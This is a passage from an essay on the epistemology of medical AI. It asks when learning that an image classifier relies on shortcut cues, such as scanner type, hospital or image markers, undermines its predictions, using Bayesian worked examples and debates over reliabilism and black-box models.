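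In a later paper, *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, Korman and Locke add that people's reasons for thinking their moral beliefs are safe depend on those same beliefs, so anything that undermines the beliefs also undermines the reasons. They conclude that the versions of Modal Security they examine either fail to block the evolutionary argument or get ordinary cases of unreliable testimony wrong.

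The explanatory condition also has problems. A person who sees a fire in the fireplace can reasonably infer that smoke is coming out of the chimney, even though that smoke does not explain the belief. Korman and Locke therefore suggest a looser condition, under which the belief need only depend on some facts of the same general kind, such as smoke the person has seen before. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* argues that one reading of their principle is implausible and that moral realists can answer the other.

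The looser condition would not rule out most faulty classifiers. Facts about pneumonia partly explain the parameters of any network trained on diagnosed X-rays, including one that learned to look for the metal token. To be useful here, the condition must require that the particular patient's disease, or something reliably connected with it, help explain the network's output for that patient.

Medicine also has an advantage over moral philosophy, because a hospital can check a network's outputs against laboratory tests, while nobody can check moral beliefs against a separate record of the moral facts. The hospital can compare how often the network gives a positive output for patients with the disease and for patients without it. If the two rates are equal, the output is no evidence of disease, whichever philosophical account is right. The hospital still has to choose which patients to count,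 which is a practical form of the problem of how to describe the method.

### A model that detects the scanner

Suppose that a model outputs "pneumonia" exactly when staff used a portable scanner. They use one for 80% of patients with pneumonia, who are often too ill to stand, and for 20% of the other patients. If 10% of all patients have pneumonia, then after a positive output the probability of disease is

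P(disease | output) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

The output has roughly tripled the probability, and the model's AUC is 0.80. Now suppose that the hospital also uses the model on a ward where everyone gets a portable scan and 10% of patients have pneumonia. The model gives a positive output for every patient there, so

P(disease | output) = (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 10%

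On this ward, the model predicts pneumonia for every patient, just as a stopped clock always shows the same time. It is therefore right about every patient who has pneumonia, but its prediction is no evidence that any of them has it.

Learning about the scanner does not change either figure. If a doctor knows only that a patient comes from the general hospital population and had a positive output, the correct probability of disease is still 31%. Knowing about the scanner helps a doctor on the ward, who might otherwise have applied the 31% figure to patients whose probability was only 10%.

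A doctor who already knows which scanner the staff used learns nothing from the model, even in the general population. Because the output depends only on the scanner,

P(disease | output, cue) = P(disease | cue)

Suppose the doctor notices that a patient had a portable scan and correctly raises the probability of disease from 10% to 31%. If the doctor then treats the model's output as independent evidence, they count the portable scan twice, which raises the odds by another factor of four and makes the probability appear to be 64%.

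This example also shows that an output is not necessarily useful just because the disease helps to explain it. In the general population, pneumonia makes some patients too ill to stand, so staff bring a portable scanner, and the model responds to the scanner. The output adds nothing for a doctor who already knows that a portable scanner was used.

Usually a doctor will only suspect that a model relies on a cue such as the scanner. Suppose that 10% of patients on a ward have pneumonia, and the doctor thinks the model is equally likely to be responding to the scanner or to signs of disease in the lungs. A model that responds to the scanner would give a positive output for every patient on the ward. One that responds to the lungs would give a positive output for 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. Averaging the two possibilities, the doctor should expect a positive output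 for 90% of patients with pneumonia and 60% of the others. One positive output then raises the probability of pneumonia from 10% to 0.09 / 0.63, or about 14%. Without the suspicion it would have risen to about 31%, so the suspicion removes most of the support but not all of it.

### Full and partial debunking

Learning how a model reached its answer fully undermines the answer if the explanation shows that the answer is not evidence for the claim in any of the conditions where people use the model. More often, the answer is still evidence, but only in some conditions or for some claims.

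Watson describes a well-known example in which a model predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die. The model was very accurate, but it rated patients who also had asthma as low-risk, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate.

Even after learning how the model reached its answer, doctors can treat its output as good evidence that a patient with asthma will survive, as long as such patients keep receiving intensive care. But the output doesn't show that the patient needs less care. If a hospital used it to decide whom to send to intensive care, it could take away the treatment that had made the prediction true.

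### Verdicts on the main cases

Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network on two hospital systems, and learning how it reached its answers partly undermines them. Their retraining experiments are strong evidence that part of its score came from recognising the hospital. As in the scanner example, this adds nothing for a doctor who already knows where the patient is. The network's ranking of patients within each hospital still has some value, but it is unclear how much of that ranking is based on the lungs. Differences between departments' scanners, for example, could also help a network rank patients within one hospital.

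What we know about how neural networks predict sex from retinal photographs does not debunk their predictions. The best-supported explanation is that the networks detect ordinary anatomical differences, which would mean that a person's sex helps to explain the output, much as temperature helps to explain a thermometer reading. Eye doctors' inability to see the cue does not undercut the predictions, since it does not suggest that the network would give the same output for men and women. This conclusion is fairly secure for healthy adult eyes. It is weaker for diseased eyes, on which Korot and colleagues' network was less accurate, and for cameras that nobody has tested.

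Learning that a network relied on the same cue could undermine a different prediction. If a network detected smoking only by detecting sex, a doctor who already knew the patient's sex would learn nothing more about smoking from the network's output.

The outputs of the networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained on X-rays also remain evidence of a patient's self-reported race, at least at American hospitals similar to those in the study. If much of the networks' accuracy comes from differences in how staff take the X-rays, the networks will be less accurate where those differences are absent, although Burns and colleagues' results suggest that they would not lose all their accuracy.

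The same outputs are much weaker evidence for claims about biology. Living conditions or imaging practice could also produce them, so they are not enough on their own to show that racial groups differ in inherited anatomy. It also isn't known whether race undermines the outputs of disease models, because a model can encode race without using it in a diagnosis.

Non-robust features are predictive on ordinary photographs from the datasets researchers have used, so learning that a classifier relies on them does not undermine its answers on those photographs. An attacker can reverse these features with a tiny change to the picture, but this does not make every answer unsafe, because even a tiny change can be unlikely to occur by chance. Someone normally has to compute it, and a classifier that is right about nearly all ordinary photographs evidently does not encounter such changes often.

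The threat therefore depends on how likely an attack is. In the earlier invented example, the brittle cue B gave 99.4% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 0.6% on attacked ones, while the sturdier cue A gave about 84% and 82%. If attackers altered one picture in ten, B would be right about 90% of the time and still do better than A. The two would be equally accurate at about 16%. On a website where anyone can upload a picture to evade a filter, attacks may be common enough to undermine the output completely. It is less certain how well these features predict labels outside the usual datasets.

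### Can a cue that nobody can check justify belief?

Some critics would reject these verdicts because they allow people to trust a network without knowing what cue it uses. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, for example, has argued against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions, such as medical ones. The objection is that people who cannot inspect the reason for an answer can never rule out a reason that would undermine it.

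Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply with a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. On their account, doctors are justified in believing a model's results if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its calculations. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses, and doctors could justifiably believe that a dose was right because the program had proved reliable.

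The account needs evidence that a model is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma adopt four sources of it from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers compare the model's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They test whether a result depends on an arbitrary feature of the model.
- They look at the record of successes and failures of similar methods.
- Experts judge the model and its results.

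Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations do not remove the need for trust. If a second program produces a heat map of what the model used, people need a reason to trust that program too. Doctors already rely on MRI scanners without fully understanding how they work.

This is a good reply to the claim that an uncheckable cue can never justify belief. People trusted thermometers before they had a correct theory of heat, and a patient can reasonably rely on a diagnostic test without knowing its chemistry. But a model is reliable only for a certain group of cases. The portable-scanner model is fairly reliable in the general population but useless on the ward, and a single reliability figure doesn't show this difference. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability can vary between institutions, and cite an AI system for cancer care that performed differently at hospitals in New York and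 Copenhagen.

The tests used to show that a model is reliable can share its flaw. DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 networks did almost perfectly on new X-rays from the same sources as their training data, but much worse on X-rays from elsewhere. A reliabilist who had seen only the first result would have had what looked like excellent evidence that the networks were reliable. Learning that the networks responded to markers in the corners of the images would then have undercut that evidence, because it would have shown that the test could not distinguish detecting the disease from detecting the source of the image. Durán and Jongsma accept that information about a model's inner workings can add to the evidence for its reliability, and by the same reasoning it can also weaken that evidence.

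A justified belief may not be enough to justify a treatment. Durán and Jongsma describe a program that correctly detects an increased risk of serious infection in a premature baby. Doctors could accept the prediction and still disagree about what to do, with some giving antibiotics immediately and others waiting for symptoms because of the side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear opaque models. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma report that several commentators doubted whether reliabilism could replace transparency.

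Even without knowing what cue a model uses, people can sometimes discover that it is being used where it is unreliable. On the ward where everyone gets a portable scan, the scanner model would give a positive output for every patient. A model that responded to the lungs, with the accuracy assumed earlier, would do so for about 26% of patients, so the chance of it giving ten positive outputs in a row is about one in 700,000. The staff would soon have good reason to stop relying on the scanner model.
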